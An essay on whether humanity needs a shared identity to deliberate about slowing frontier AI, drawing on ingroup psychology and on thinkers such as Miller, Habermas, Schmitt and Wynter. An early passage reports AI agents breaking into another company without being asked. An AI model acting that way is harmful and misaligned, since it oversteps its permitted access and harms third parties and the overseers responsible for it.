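# Global deliberation and the search for a shared human identity in the age of advanced AI

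## What a shared human identity and global deliberation mean

A shared human identity is a sense of belonging to humanity as a whole, as distinct from a nation, faith or other smaller group. Global deliberation is discussion across borders in which participants exchange reasons and may change their minds before a decision is made. The idea of a bond among all people is ancient. Hackett and Hamer (2023), in *Global human identification*, find versions of it in Diogenes of Sinope, Bartolomé de Las Casas and Gandhi. Advanced AI has made this idea a practical matter, because a handful of companies in a few countries now make choices that could affect everyone. One such choice is whether to slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time.

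By late 2026 people inside those companies were asking for a slowdown. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The same month, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to attack it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave two reasons for slowing down: that incident and a sharp acceleration in progress since the summer, which he attributed to AI systems having begun to help build their successors. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises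 AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had held back too. It put off the first large stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The companies are describing their own conduct and have an interest in looking careful, but both say they lost ground to rivals because of the delays.

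Who would decide on a slowdown that went further than this? The "we" in Amodei's title refers to different people as his plan goes on. He begins with his own company, which commits to letting outside evaluators work among its staff. He then turns to companies and governments in democratic countries, and finally to an attempt by those governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, Amodei (2026) drew a sharper boundary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which excludes China's government from the "we". TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China called the pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote more broadly that "soon society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI may become, but did not say in that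 post which society he meant.

How many parties must agree for an AI slowdown to work is partly a factual question. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower work, far longer than the American lead over China, so a deal between the two countries is probably necessary. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind and argues that much of its progress depends on following American work closely. If American companies slowed, Chinese companies would have less to follow, and the United States could perhaps act alone. Neither answer gives a person in Peru or Nigeria any part in the decision. Whether such a person is entitled to one is a separate question that doesn't depend on how far behind China is.

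### Where "us" and "them" come from

In psychology, social identity is the part of a person's sense of self that comes from belonging to a group. A group the person counts as "us" is an ingroup, and a group they count as "them" is an outgroup. Much of what researchers know about how people make this distinction began with experiments on English schoolboys, which Henri Tajfel of the University of Bristol described in his 1970 *Scientific American* article "Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination".

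Other psychologists had explained discrimination by conflict over resources or by hostile personalities. Tajfel planned to start with groups whose members had no shared history, no contact with each other and nothing to fight over. He expected no discrimination between such groups, and would then add features until it appeared.

The first experiment had 64 boys aged 14 and 15, all from one school, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. The boys guessed how many dots had flashed onto a screen. The experimenters then told each boy privately which group he belonged to, such as the "overestimators" or the "underestimators". The boys believed their guesses had decided this, but the experimenters had sorted them at random. Each boy then divided small sums, in units of a tenth of a penny, between two others, knowing their groups but not their names. He could never give money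 to himself, as Open Textbooks notes, so ordinary greed could not explain his choices. When the two recipients came from different groups, a large majority of boys gave more to the one from their own. When both came from the same group, the boys divided the money fairly.

A further experiment, with 48 boys according to Neeson's *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination*, grouped them by their supposed preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky and tested what they wanted when they divided money. Each choice was now a row of thirteen boxes, each holding a pair of payments. Suppose the pairs run from 7 for a boy's own group and 1 for the other, through 13 each in the middle, to 19 for his own group and 25 for the other. The last box pays his own group the most and has the highest total. The first box pays his own group 12 units less, but puts it 6 ahead of the other group instead of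 6 behind. Tajfel's boys cared about being ahead. They gave up money that the two groups together could have had, and in some choices money for their own group too, to widen the gap.

*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) famously concluded that people favour their own group even when neither personal gain nor existing hostility can explain it. The finding has held up reasonably well. *Minimal Group Effect* (Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas) describes a 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup that found the same favouritism in all 20 countries it covered. This matters because most of the earlier participants were white, middle-class university students in rich countries.

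The boys only divided pennies. They did not show hatred, and nobody asked them to hurt anyone. The size of the effect also varies a good deal. It differed between countries in the 2025 study, and an earlier comparison found more favouritism among Americans than among Japanese. A 2017 meta-analysis by Pechar and Kranton, which Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues also summarise, found that reminders of egalitarian values weakened favouritism, while appeals to loyalty or competition and a sense of common fate within the ingroup strengthened it. The result on common fate matters to anyone who hopes that a common danger will bring people together, because in these experiments a sense of common fate within one group made its members treat the other group worse.

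The boys were as fair when dividing between two members of the other group as between two members of their own. Unfairness appeared when the two recipients came from different groups. The fair divisions therefore don't show that putting everybody in one group would make people fair to everybody. Sharing a group with the recipients had not made the boys more generous, and none of them faced a situation with only one group.

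Tajfel and Turner (1979) built social identity theory on these findings in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*. People sort themselves and others into groups, take some of those groups as part of who they are, and compare them with other groups. Because a group's standing reflects on its members, they want their group to compare well, which would explain why a lead over the other group could be worth more to the boys than money. Turner later added that people can categorise themselves at different levels, from the individual up to the human species. Humanity, the widest category in his scheme, is a superordinate identity, meaning one that contains groups otherwise seen as separate, as a nation contains its regions. But people compare a nation with other nations, and it is much less obvious what they would compare humanity with.

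### Four meanings of shared humanity

People who appeal to "humanity" usually conflate several things. The simplest is membership in the human species, which includes people who never think about it and people who despise most other humans. A badly handled AI system could harm any of them, but being human doesn't determine how a person feels or how much say they have.

Feeling close to all humans is a psychological state that varies enormously between people, and it is different from accepting duties to all humans. Someone can believe on religious or philosophical grounds that every life counts equally, and send money abroad each month, without feeling any warmth towards the strangers who receive it. Amodei appealed to duty when he wrote that "we owe it to humanity to try" (quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026). His wording separates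 "we", who owe the duty, from "humanity", to whom it is owed, and gives humanity no role in deciding how to fulfil it.

If all humans belonged to one political community, they would make binding decisions together, obey them even when outvoted, and be able to remove the people who govern them. No such community exists, and the members of the United Nations are states, not individuals. A voter in Ohio can help replace a senator who writes a bad AI law, but a voter in Peru can't, however close she feels to Ohioans and however seriously they take their duties to her.

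The distinctions also show up in data. Experiments by Sparkman and colleagues on American participants, summarised by Hackett and Hamer, strengthened people's sense of a bond with all humanity but did not change their concern for it. The choice of label matters too. In a study by Carmona and colleagues of host communities' willingness to help migrants, people who identified strongly with "humans" were more willing to help, while those who identified with "citizens of the world" were more likely to oppose helping, even though both phrases cover the same people. One possible explanation is that "citizen" brings to mind membership and its conditions, though a correlation can't establish that.

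### Measuring identification with all humanity

Identification with all humanity is a feeling of closeness to, and concern for, people everywhere. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire that the psychologist Sam McFarland and his colleagues published in 2012. Respondents answer each of its nine questions three times on a five-point scale, once each for people in their community, in their country, and all over the world. For example, they rate how close they feel to each group, how often they use the word "we" for it, and how much they care when bad things happen to its members.

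A person's score comes from their answers about people all over the world. Some respondents feel warmly about everybody, so researchers can also control for the answers about community and country to isolate the part specific to humanity. Respondents can give top marks to all three groups, so someone can score high and still identify strongly with their country. Psychologists use the term dual identity for holding a wider identity and a narrower one at the same time.

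People who score high on identification with all humanity show more support for human rights, more concern about global problems and less tendency to see outsiders as less than human, according to research reviewed in *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity* (Hamer and McFarland, 2023). The paper treats this trait as distinct from empathy and from universalism (valuing the welfare of all people), though both predict it. It also reports two studies, of 313 American students and a representative sample of 1,000 Poles. Adults who recalled friendships and mutual help across group lines in childhood scored higher, even after the researchers controlled for empathy and universalism. These results are suggestive, but adults who feel close to humanity may remember more such friendships.

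All of this relies on self-reports. Hamer and McFarland describe the trait as relatively stable, but it can change. Wlodarczyk and colleagues, also in the collection that Hackett and Hamer edited, found that scores for identification with humanity fell in Spain and Chile over two months of strict pandemic lockdown.

### Deliberation by governments and by the public

Deliberation is discussion in which participants must give reasons, listen to other people's, and be open to changing their minds before a decision. An opinion poll records what people already think, and a referendum counts their votes. People may deliberate before either, but neither requires it. Bargaining doesn't require it either, since two sides can trade concessions without changing their opinions.

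Amodei argues that slowing down would allow time for "necessary public deliberations", and separately that governments should coordinate across borders. These two activities involve different people. In talks between governments, delegates speak for states and usually arrive with instructions, and a delegate persuaded by the other side still has to persuade their own government. But these talks carry authority, because a government that signs an agreement can change its laws, inspect a data centre or fine a company. The incident hotline between the United States and China that Amodei welcomed in November is a modest result of such talks.

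Members of the public speak for themselves, so they are freer than diplomats to say that an argument has changed their minds. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lottery learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. But these assemblies lack diplomats' authority. A thousand people drawn from every continent might reach a thoughtful view on slowing AI, but no company would have to follow it. Calling both diplomacy and citizens' assemblies "global deliberation" makes it easy to mistake an agreement between two presidents for humanity's considered judgement, or an assembly's report for a policy.

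### Three views

Some thinkers argue that humanity needs a common identity because people make sacrifices for those they count as "us", and slowing AI development would require large sacrifices of profit, national advantage and perhaps earlier cures. Gordon Allport, a founder of the study of prejudice, thought human conflict would be endless unless humanity became a common ingroup. Later psychologists developed a related idea into the common ingroup identity model, according to which groups become friendlier when they come to see themselves as one.

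Critics answer that nobody can speak for all of humanity, because anyone who claims to has a particular background and tends to describe "the human" in terms that suit people like themselves. In the dispute over pacing, for example, the plan's American author thinks he owes it to humanity, but Beijing sees it as a manoeuvre against China.

A third view holds that the search for a shared identity is unnecessary because agreed rules are enough. Rivals who neither like nor trust each other can accept the same limit for different reasons, as long as each can check that the other is complying. The United States and the Soviet Union signed nuclear arms treaties without any sense of being one people. However, an expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating those treaties.

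Evidence could help settle several of the disputes between these views. Does identifying with humanity make people cooperate, or do cooperative people simply score higher on the questionnaire? Have states and unions that tried to create a common identity succeeded, and what did the groups they absorbed lose? Would AI serve as the outsider that humanity has lacked, or would people divide over it as they do over most things? Other disputes are harder to test. It is unclear whether people of different faiths and philosophies could accept any single account of what being human is, and whether rules would survive a crisis among parties who feel nothing for one another. Time is also a concern. Anthropic's delay, which Amodei called very substantial, lasted six weeks, while treaties have usually taken years to negotiate and identities have usually taken generations to form.

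## The view that humanity needs a common identity

People who think humanity needs a common identity doubt that anyone will make sacrifices to slow AI for the sake of strangers. Their argument starts from national politics, where nearly all of the millions who vote for the losing side in an election keep paying taxes to the government they voted against.

### Why people accept losing

David Miller, a political philosopher at Oxford, explained this by reciprocity in *The idea of global citizenship*, a lecture he first gave in 2009. Discussion doesn't settle every disagreement, so people who live together need an authority, such as a parliament, whose decisions bind all of them. The losers accept a decision because they expect to benefit from later ones, and the winners don't push for measures that the other side could never accept. Citizens need a strong form of this reciprocity, in which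 they must know who their fellow citizens are, expect them to act as citizens, and know enough about their beliefs and interests to judge what they could live with.

Defenders of nationality think that people who share a national identity trust each other and their institutions more, and that this trust makes them readier to support democracy and comply with policies that social justice requires. Lenard and Miller set out this reasoning in *Trust and National Identity*. On this view, a taxpayer in London who will never visit Sunderland helps to pay for its hospitals partly because she sees the patients as her own people and expects that they would do the same for her. In *Testing the national identity argument*, Miller and Ali (2013) describe a strong version, which holds that citizens of a democracy need a shared national identity to motivate them to pursue social justice at all. If that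 is right, a binding global decision on AI that leaves some countries worse off would seem to need a shared human identity.

Miller doesn't draw that conclusion. He says global citizenship is something we don't have "and foreseeably can't have". He doesn't object to people feeling close to humanity or accepting duties to it, but he denies that either makes them fellow citizens. He compares repainting classrooms at your local school with travelling to Quito to repaint classrooms there. The trip to Quito is charity, because you and the people of Quito don't share a scheme in which each can expect the other to contribute in turn. Using Miller's argument to support a human identity therefore means accepting his premise about solidarity but rejecting his judgement about how far solidarity can extend.

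The premise has decent experimental support. Lenard and Miller describe a study by Platow and colleagues in which participants could take six dollars or choose one of two envelopes. A different person had filled each envelope after receiving sixteen dollars to share however they liked, so it could hold anything from nothing to all sixteen. Most participants gave up the six dollars when they knew that the person who had filled an envelope belonged to their own group, such as their academic department, and that this person knew it too. When they believed the other person didn't know, they took the six dollars. Participants also knew that everyone who filled an envelope was human, but that didn't persuade them to take the risk. A defender of human identity could reply that the researchers had drawn participants' attention to the department but not to their shared humanity.

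Drawing attention to a wider identity can reduce bias between groups. Charnysh and colleagues gave Hindus in India a small sum and asked them to donate to the victims of a fire. Participants favoured victims in a Hindu neighbourhood over those in a Muslim one, but this bias disappeared when they first saw a picture of India in the colours of the national flag. Robinson studied people on the border between Malawi and Zambia, using a game in which they transferred money to an anonymous partner. Those who identified most strongly as Malawian trusted Malawians from other ethnic groups as much as they trusted their own.

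Lenard and Miller qualify the Malawian result. Trust across ethnic lines was found mainly among people who agreed with statements such as "we are more the same than we are different". Pride in being Malawian mattered less. A common identity may therefore work best among people who think its members are alike, which is harder to believe of eight billion people than of one country. Surveys they review also suggest that inclusive identities have weaker effects. People who define their nation by its political values and institutions, which newcomers can adopt, trust strangers slightly more, while defining it by ancestry and custom lowers trust by a larger amount. An identity open to every human would have to be inclusive.

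Greater national pride can also go with less support for redistribution, as the economist Moses Shayo found in 2009. *The Future Soul of Europe*, a reply to Miller, disputes that nationality is the only source of trust, and suggests that a common commitment to just institutions might create it without a shared culture.

### Allport's widening circles

Gordon Allport was more hopeful than Miller about loyalty to humanity as a whole. In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) he drew a person's loyalties as nested circles, with the family at the centre, followed by the neighbourhood, city, state, nation, racial stock and finally all of humanity. He thought loyalty to humanity was hard to achieve but possible, and that people could keep their smaller loyalties alongside it. In his view, loyalties that clash are nearly always of the same scope. A man with two wives has conflicting loyalties, as does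 a spy who serves two countries, but many people love both their family and their country.

Miller finds a similar picture in Cicero, whose circles ran from family and friends out to the fellowship of all people, united by reason and speech. Diogenes, in contrast, called himself a citizen of the world to deny that his origins mattered. Like Cicero, Allport keeps the inner circles. The dispute over pacing AI poses a problem for his view because a government that gives up its lead over a rival for humanity's sake puts a wider circle ahead of a narrower one.

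Brewer's *Ingroup love or outgroup hate* describes an older theory in which scarcity drove people to band together, and war then produced both loyalty within the group and hostility towards outsiders. If this theory is right, a shared human identity would be even harder to build, because a humanity with nobody to fight would inspire little loyalty. Brewer herself argues that people can be attached to their own group without being hostile to others. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif stressed conflict, but he also thought that ingroups form when people need each other to reach a common goal. Avoiding a catastrophe from AI could be such a goal, whether or not people also come to see AI as an outsider.

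### Turning two groups into one

Allport's circles don't explain how someone moves from a narrow loyalty to a wider one. The psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed a mechanism in their common ingroup identity model, which they and their colleagues summarise in *Recategorization and Prosocial Behavior*.

The model begins with two groups whose members favour their own. They then come to think of themselves as a single group, perhaps because of a membership they already share, such as a school or a nation, or a common goal or fate. Gaertner and Dovidio call this change recategorisation. Former outsiders now benefit from the favouritism that people show towards their own group. Nobody has to become less biased, which makes the model attractive to anyone who wants to extend it to humanity.

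The researchers tested it in 1997 with a version of Tajfel's groups. Participants worked in separate groups of supposed "overestimators" and "underestimators". The researchers then encouraged some participants to see everyone as one group, and others to keep seeing two. Next, each participant heard a recording of a woman who had fallen ill and couldn't finish an important project. She was from either the participant's original group or the other one. Participants could help her by putting up posters to recruit volunteers.

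Participants who still saw two groups agreed to put up an average of 4.83 posters for a member of their own group and 2.25 for a member of the other. Those who saw one group agreed to put up an average of 3.08 for someone from their original group and 3.92 for someone from the other. In this experiment, a common identity removed the bias against outsiders, as the model predicts, but help for original insiders fell by about as much as help for outsiders rose. If the conditions were of similar size, people were therefore no more helpful overall (an average of 3.54 posters with two groups and 3.50 with one).

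A field study outside the University of Delaware's football stadium was more encouraging. Black and White interviewers, each wearing a hat from one of the two competing universities, asked fans for an interview about food. White fans agreed 59 percent of the time when a Black interviewer wore the hat of the fans' own university, and 36 percent when the interviewer wore the rival's. The hat made no significant difference for White interviewers. This shows that a shared identity can increase cooperation across a serious social division. However, the study took place on a match day, among supporters of a rival university, and humanity as a whole has no comparable rival group.

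### Why the model gained a dual identity

Gaertner and Dovidio came to see that people often resist becoming one group. A religion or an ethnic community meets needs that a larger group may not, and telling people how similar they are to outsiders can lead them to defend what makes them distinct. People also keep encountering the old boundaries in everyday life. Gaertner and Dovidio therefore revised their model to include dual identities, such as being both Black and American.

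Majorities and minorities tend to prefer different forms of common identity. In the research that Dovidio and colleagues review, White Americans preferred a single common identity and Black Americans preferred a dual one. *Commonality and the complexity of "we"* connects these preferences to power, because members of a majority want to preserve a system that benefits them, while members of a minority want to improve their position. A majority may also treat its own traits as the standard for everyone, which psychologists call ingroup projection.

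Two experiments at Colgate University found that White students could react badly to a dual identity. Participants watched an interview with a Black student, who was working with the researchers and described himself as primarily a Colgate student, a Black person or a Black Colgate student. In one experiment, he later asked for help with a project. Participants offered to distribute an average of 2.73 posters if he had called himself simply a Colgate student, but only about half a poster if he had mentioned being Black, whether or not he also mentioned Colgate. In the other experiment, participants volunteered more time for a Black student organisation when he had mentioned only the university.

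The pattern isn't universal. In Portugal, Rebelo and colleagues found that a single common identity reduced bias more among Black children, while a dual identity tended to reduce it among White children. Dovidio and colleagues think the difference may reflect Portugal's more recent immigration. Whatever the reason, a version of human identity that one group finds welcoming may put another group off.

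### Can an AI change who counts as "us"?

Most of this research used short texts or staged encounters, which are hard to repeat for millions of people. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) tested a chatbot instead. The researchers recruited 851 White American adults and analyzed data from the 658 who remained after attention checks. Each participant explained their view of immigration from Latin America and then had a five-round conversation with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Depending on the condition, the chatbot argued that immigrants and other Americans shared one identity, that immigrants could be both Latin American and American, or that the groups were separate. In a control condition, it talked about everyday technology.

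Both the common-identity and dual-identity conversations made participants see immigrants as less separate from Americans, by about three tenths of a standard deviation. But the common-identity conversation didn't lead participants to see everyone as one group, which was its purpose. Behaviour didn't change either. Participants could give an email address to up to three organisations that help immigrants, and they signed up for an average of 0.30 after the common-identity conversation, 0.31 after the dual-identity one and 0.27 in the control condition. These differences are well within what would be expected by chance.

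The researchers did find a small increase in participants' stated willingness to act for immigrants, for example by signing petitions. It appeared when they combined the common-identity and dual-identity conditions and compared them with the other two, an analysis they hadn't planned. They also changed their rule for excluding participants after seeing the data. In the common-identity condition, 65 percent of participants failed a question about what the chatbot had mainly discussed, and many of them thought it had argued for a dual identity. The researchers kept the people who gave that answer. Under the original rule, the link between seeing less separation and being willing to act was not statistically significant.

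Participants had only one conversation, and the researchers measured its effects immediately. Few people signed up in any condition, so the experiment could have missed a modest change in behaviour. Immigration is also an unusually heated subject. The chatbot promoted an American identity, which comes with a flag, a common government and a long history. A chatbot promoting a human identity would have fewer such things to appeal to. The chatbot arguing for separation changed none of the measures of how participants saw the groups, which is mildly reassuring.

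### Solidarity among world citizens

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought a weaker solidarity would be enough at the global level, as long as global institutions had limited tasks. He argued that world citizens already share moral outrage when a government massacres or tortures people. This fits his account in *The Concept of Human Dignity and the Realistic Utopia of Human Rights*, where he says that human rights developed in response to specific violations of human dignity. He thought these shared reactions could support an international body with the means to keep the peace and protect human rights. But he opposed a world state, as *Habermas, the States and the Worldwide Society* notes.

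In Habermas's view, world citizens lack a people's shared sense of who they are and how they want to live, which forms through a common history and political culture. This shared sense lets members of a people ask each other for sacrifices. Applied to AI, his distinction suggests that people everywhere might support a ban on using AI to kill civilians, where the victims are obvious. Decisions about how fast to develop AI, and who should bear the burden of waiting, involve no single victim to be outraged about, and they require the kind of sacrifice that he thought world citizens had no basis for demanding.

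Cosmopolitans, who hold that every person has equal moral standing regardless of nationality, reply that nobody chooses where to be born. *The cosmopolitan strikes back* (2011) defends this kind of argument against Miller, who thinks we owe equality to fellow nationals but only a sufficient minimum to everyone else. The argument may show that people should care more about foreigners, but not that they do or that they would accept losing a vote to them.

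A better reply to Habermas builds on his own view that nations are a modern creation through which strangers learned to feel responsible for one another. If people could learn to feel responsible for millions of compatriots they would never meet, perhaps they could learn to feel responsible for everyone. Habermas's answer was that a self-governing people has to distinguish members from non-members, and humanity has no non-members. Miller, although a critic of global citizenship, gives cosmopolitans some support. He rejects the claim that citizenship requires other citizenships alongside it, because Romans valued theirs without respecting any rival. But the Romans could still compare themselves with slaves and foreigners.

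### Could AI create a global consciousness?

Jamie Metzl, a futurist and former US National Security Council official, hopes that AI could widen people's loyalties. In *Can AI Foster a Global Consciousness?* he notes that writing helped spread the major religions and that Protestantism owed much of its success to the printing press. People already seek advice from chatbots trained on scripture. He imagines asking a future AI to study all of humanity's religious and secular traditions and write a manifesto on balancing the needs of smaller communities with those of humanity as a whole. He points out that the Talmud began as interpretation and became sacred, so an AI's interpretation might too.

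The history supports his argument less than he wants. Printing helped Protestantism succeed, and so helped split Western Christianity. Chatbots built separately for Hindus, Muslims and Christians could just as easily reinforce the group identities people already have.

Metzl's main analogy is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after training on thousands of human games. He sees it as the combined wisdom of human players, and credits it with a "God move" in the fourth game that no human had considered. But Lee made that move, and it won him that game. AlphaGo's most celebrated move came in the second game. More importantly, Go's rules determine who won, so experts who doubted a strange move could see whether it worked. There is no such test for the right balance between a community and humanity, and people of different faiths disagree about what would count as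 winning.

Metzl also suggests programming a concern for the common good into the AI systems that people use every day. This is more practical than a manifesto, and the experiment by Jeboda and colleagues is a small test of a similar idea. Its chatbot weakened a boundary in people's minds but didn't change what they did. The manifesto faces a further difficulty because it would need a community ready to receive it, and Metzl wants it to create that community. The Talmud, by contrast, gained its authority over centuries in a community that already shared a law and argued about how to live by it.

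## The view that no one can speak for all of humanity

Metzl's manifesto for humanity would need someone to choose the AI, pick the traditions it studied and decide when its answer was good enough. Those people would have their own backgrounds and beliefs. Critics of a common human identity think this problem has no solution, because anyone who speaks for humanity belongs to one part of it. Three versions of this argument rest on different grounds, so a reader can accept one and reject the other two. The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt based his on power and war, the Jamaican writer and philosopher Sylvia Wynter based hers on European history, and the psychologists Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel based theirs on how people picture any group that contains their own.

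### Schmitt on wars for humanity

Schmitt thought that politics rests on a distinction between friends and enemies, meaning groups that are ready to kill and die in the extreme case. In *The Concept of the Political*, whose first version appeared in 1927, he argued that humanity can't wage war because it has no enemy, "at least not on this planet". A state that says it is fighting for humanity is still fighting another state, and it has claimed for itself a word that covers both sides.

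Schmitt thought that claiming to fight for humanity made wars crueller. A state can make peace with an ordinary enemy, but an enemy of humanity is an outlaw, and it is hard to say what limits apply to the treatment of outlaws. His example was the native peoples of North America, whom Francis Bacon had described as "proscribed by nature itself" for eating human flesh. Their extermination followed. Schmitt added that a people might one day be outlawed just for being unable to pay its debts, presumably with Germany's war reparations in mind.

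Schmitt also asked who would hold the "frightening power" of a worldwide economic and technical organisation. This question applies to AI better than his remarks on war do. A global body able to stop a company's training run would need inspectors, access to data centres and a way to punish refusal, and whoever controlled it would have great power over everyone else. Similar worries may lie behind the American government's rejection of global AI governance in 2025 and China's complaint that the pacing proposal is a Cold War tactic.

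Schmitt sided with the Nazis after they took power in 1933. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he defended Hitler's killings of political opponents and helped to purge German law of Jewish influence. He lost power in 1936, when rivals attacked him as an opportunist, but he never repented. His argument about humanity also suited German interests. He regarded new legal limits on war as a way for the victors of the First World War to outlaw any German attempt to reverse the result. This history is a good reason to ask how much of his argument depends on his other beliefs, though it doesn't refute the argument.

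Part of Schmitt's argument doesn't depend on his theory that politics requires enemies. Governments do present their own aims as humanity's, which makes their opponents look like criminals. But his claim that humanity can never be a political community does depend on that theory, because he defined a political community by its readiness to fight outsiders, and humanity has none. Miller also doubts that humanity could be a political community, but because people across the world lack trust and mutual expectations, which could in principle change.

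Schmitt's prediction about cruelty is the weakest part of his argument. He admired the European order before 1914, in which states recognised each other as lawful enemies without asking whose cause was just, and he credited it with protecting civilians, but it did little for those in the colonies. Nazi Germany then murdered millions of civilians without invoking humanity, while fighting openly for the supremacy of one people. An appeal to humanity can also restrain a war. Schmitt himself said that an enemy doesn't stop being human, so a government that treats its enemies as less than human is misusing the word, and its victims can point this out. He also acknowledged that people in the eighteenth century had invoked humanity against aristocratic privilege.

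### Mouffe's democratic version

In *The Challenge of Carl Schmitt* (1999), the political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that the left should take Schmitt seriously despite his support for Hitler. She agrees with him that discussion cannot remove conflict from politics, but she denies that political opponents have to be enemies. She distinguishes an enemy, whom people want to destroy, from an adversary, whose ideas they fight while accepting the adversary's right to defend them. She thinks democratic institutions should turn enemies into adversaries by giving them real alternatives to argue over and a fair way to win, an approach she calls agonism. She also thinks that when leaders announce a consensus that doesn't exist, people who disagree have no legitimate outlet and may turn to movements that reject democracy.

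An agonist would distrust any statement about what humanity wants from AI. Someone with a disease that faster research might cure has a reason to oppose a slowdown, and so does a country that hopes to catch up with the leaders. On Mouffe's view, a global forum should let these opponents organise, publish their dissent and try to reverse a decision to slow down, rather than tell them that they have misunderstood the common interest.

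The adversaries Mouffe describes accept liberty and equality as principles and disagree about what these require, but the American and Chinese governments don't share even that much. In later work Mouffe answered that the world should have several regional powers, none able to impose its model on the rest. This gives up on a single political contest and leaves open what would keep the peace between the powers. AI also makes losing harder to accept, because if a government's decision led to an AI system that nobody could control, the losers might never get another chance.

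### Wynter on Man and the human

Schmitt thought that people who claim to speak for humanity are cheating, but in Wynter's account they may be sincere. In her 2003 essay "Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom", she argued that the West has presented one conception of the human, which she calls Man, as if it were the human itself. She calls this overrepresentation.

In Wynter's account, medieval Europeans divided people mainly by religion, into Christians on one side and infidels and heretics on the other. From the Renaissance onwards, European thinkers increasingly defined man by his reason and his membership of a state. This allowed them to describe the indigenous Americans and Africans whom Europeans were conquering and enslaving as lacking reason. A second version of Man took shape from the late eighteenth century, under the influence of economics and later of Darwin.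 The model human was now a successful competitor for scarce resources, and colonised people and the poor looked like evolution's failures. Wynter argues that each time, the ideal of one class in one region became the standard for judging everyone.

Bartolomé de Las Casas, an early and unusually brave advocate of shared humanity, meant well but still left some people out. At Valladolid in 1550 and 1551, he defended indigenous Americans against Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who thought their supposed inferiority justified conquest. Yet Las Casas had earlier proposed bringing enslaved Africans to the Americas to spare the indigenous population. He came to regret this, but he had overlooked Africans for years.

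Several critics of AI have taken up Wynter's argument or made similar ones. Katherine McKittrick, one of her leading interpreters, connects it in *Dear Science and Other Stories* (2021) to predictive algorithms, whose categories she thinks carry older racial assumptions about who is fully human. In *Race After Technology* (2019), Ruha Benjamin objects that people who look forward to moving beyond the human assume everyone has already had the chance to be treated as human. The record of who writes AI ethics guidelines gives these critics some support. In 2019 Jobin, Ienca and Vayena surveyed 84 sets of guidelines and found no African or South American country represented independently of international organisations. That has since changed somewhat, and the African Union adopted an AI strategy for the continent in 2024.

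Counting authors shows who took part, but a guideline can be sound even if only Europeans and Americans wrote it. To show that a guideline is parochial, a critic has to find something in it that fits one way of life and not others. A rule that relies on each individual's consent, for example, might work badly where families make medical decisions together. Critics can often show this, but they have to do so separately for each guideline.

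Wynter wants an account of the human that replaces Man and covers the whole species. She describes humans as living by the stories they tell about themselves as well as by their biology. She draws on the Martinican poet Aimé Césaire, who attacked European humanism for its racism and called for one "made to the measure of the world". Critics of false universals often want a better universal in this way. To say that Man misrepresents humanity, Wynter needs some idea of the humanity it misrepresents. Her argument therefore counts against particular claims to speak for everyone, but leaves open whether someone could make a better one. A sceptic can reply that earlier universalists also thought they were correcting a false universal, and that Wynter's storytelling human may look just as local in a century.

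### How people picture a group that contains their own

Mummendey and Wenzel's model addresses what people think the wider group is like, a question the common ingroup identity model leaves open. Their model applies even where there is no dishonest government or colonial history.

*Superordinate identities and intergroup conflict* (Wenzel, Mummendey and Waldzus, 2007) explains ingroup projection, the tendency of groups to see their own traits as typical of a larger group they share. People can compare two groups only through something the groups have in common, so biologists and sociologists compare themselves as scientists. Because they value being scientists, they use their idea of the typical or ideal scientist, called a prototype, as a standard. Each group wants to do well by that standard, so biologists tend to think that real scientists run experiments, as biologists do. Each group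 therefore sees itself as closer to the prototype than the other group thinks it is, and sees the other group's differences as failures to be what a scientist should be.

Waldzus, Mummendey and Wenzel (2005), in *When "Different" Means "Worse"*, tested whether Germans have a fixed picture of Europeans. In an online study, 213 Germans rated Germans and either Italians or the British on twelve attributes, then rated Europeans on the same list. Six of the attributes, such as orderly and punctual, usually set Germans apart from Italians. The other six, such as easygoing and companionable, usually set them apart from the British. Participants' picture of Europeans depended on the comparison nation. Europeans seemed relatively more orderly to those who had been thinking about Italians, and relatively more easygoing to those who had been thinking about the British.

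The researchers also calculated how typical of Europeans each participant thought Germans and the other nation were. For each nation, they measured the distance between its ratings and those of Europeans by squaring the difference on each attribute, adding up the squares and taking the square root. They then subtracted the German distance from the other nation's, so a higher score meant that the participant saw Germans as more typical of Europeans than the other nation was. Participants with higher scores tended to be less friendly towards the other nation, with a moderate correlation of −0.30. Most participants still liked the other nation, and the average attitude towards it was 1.26 on a scale from −4 to 4.

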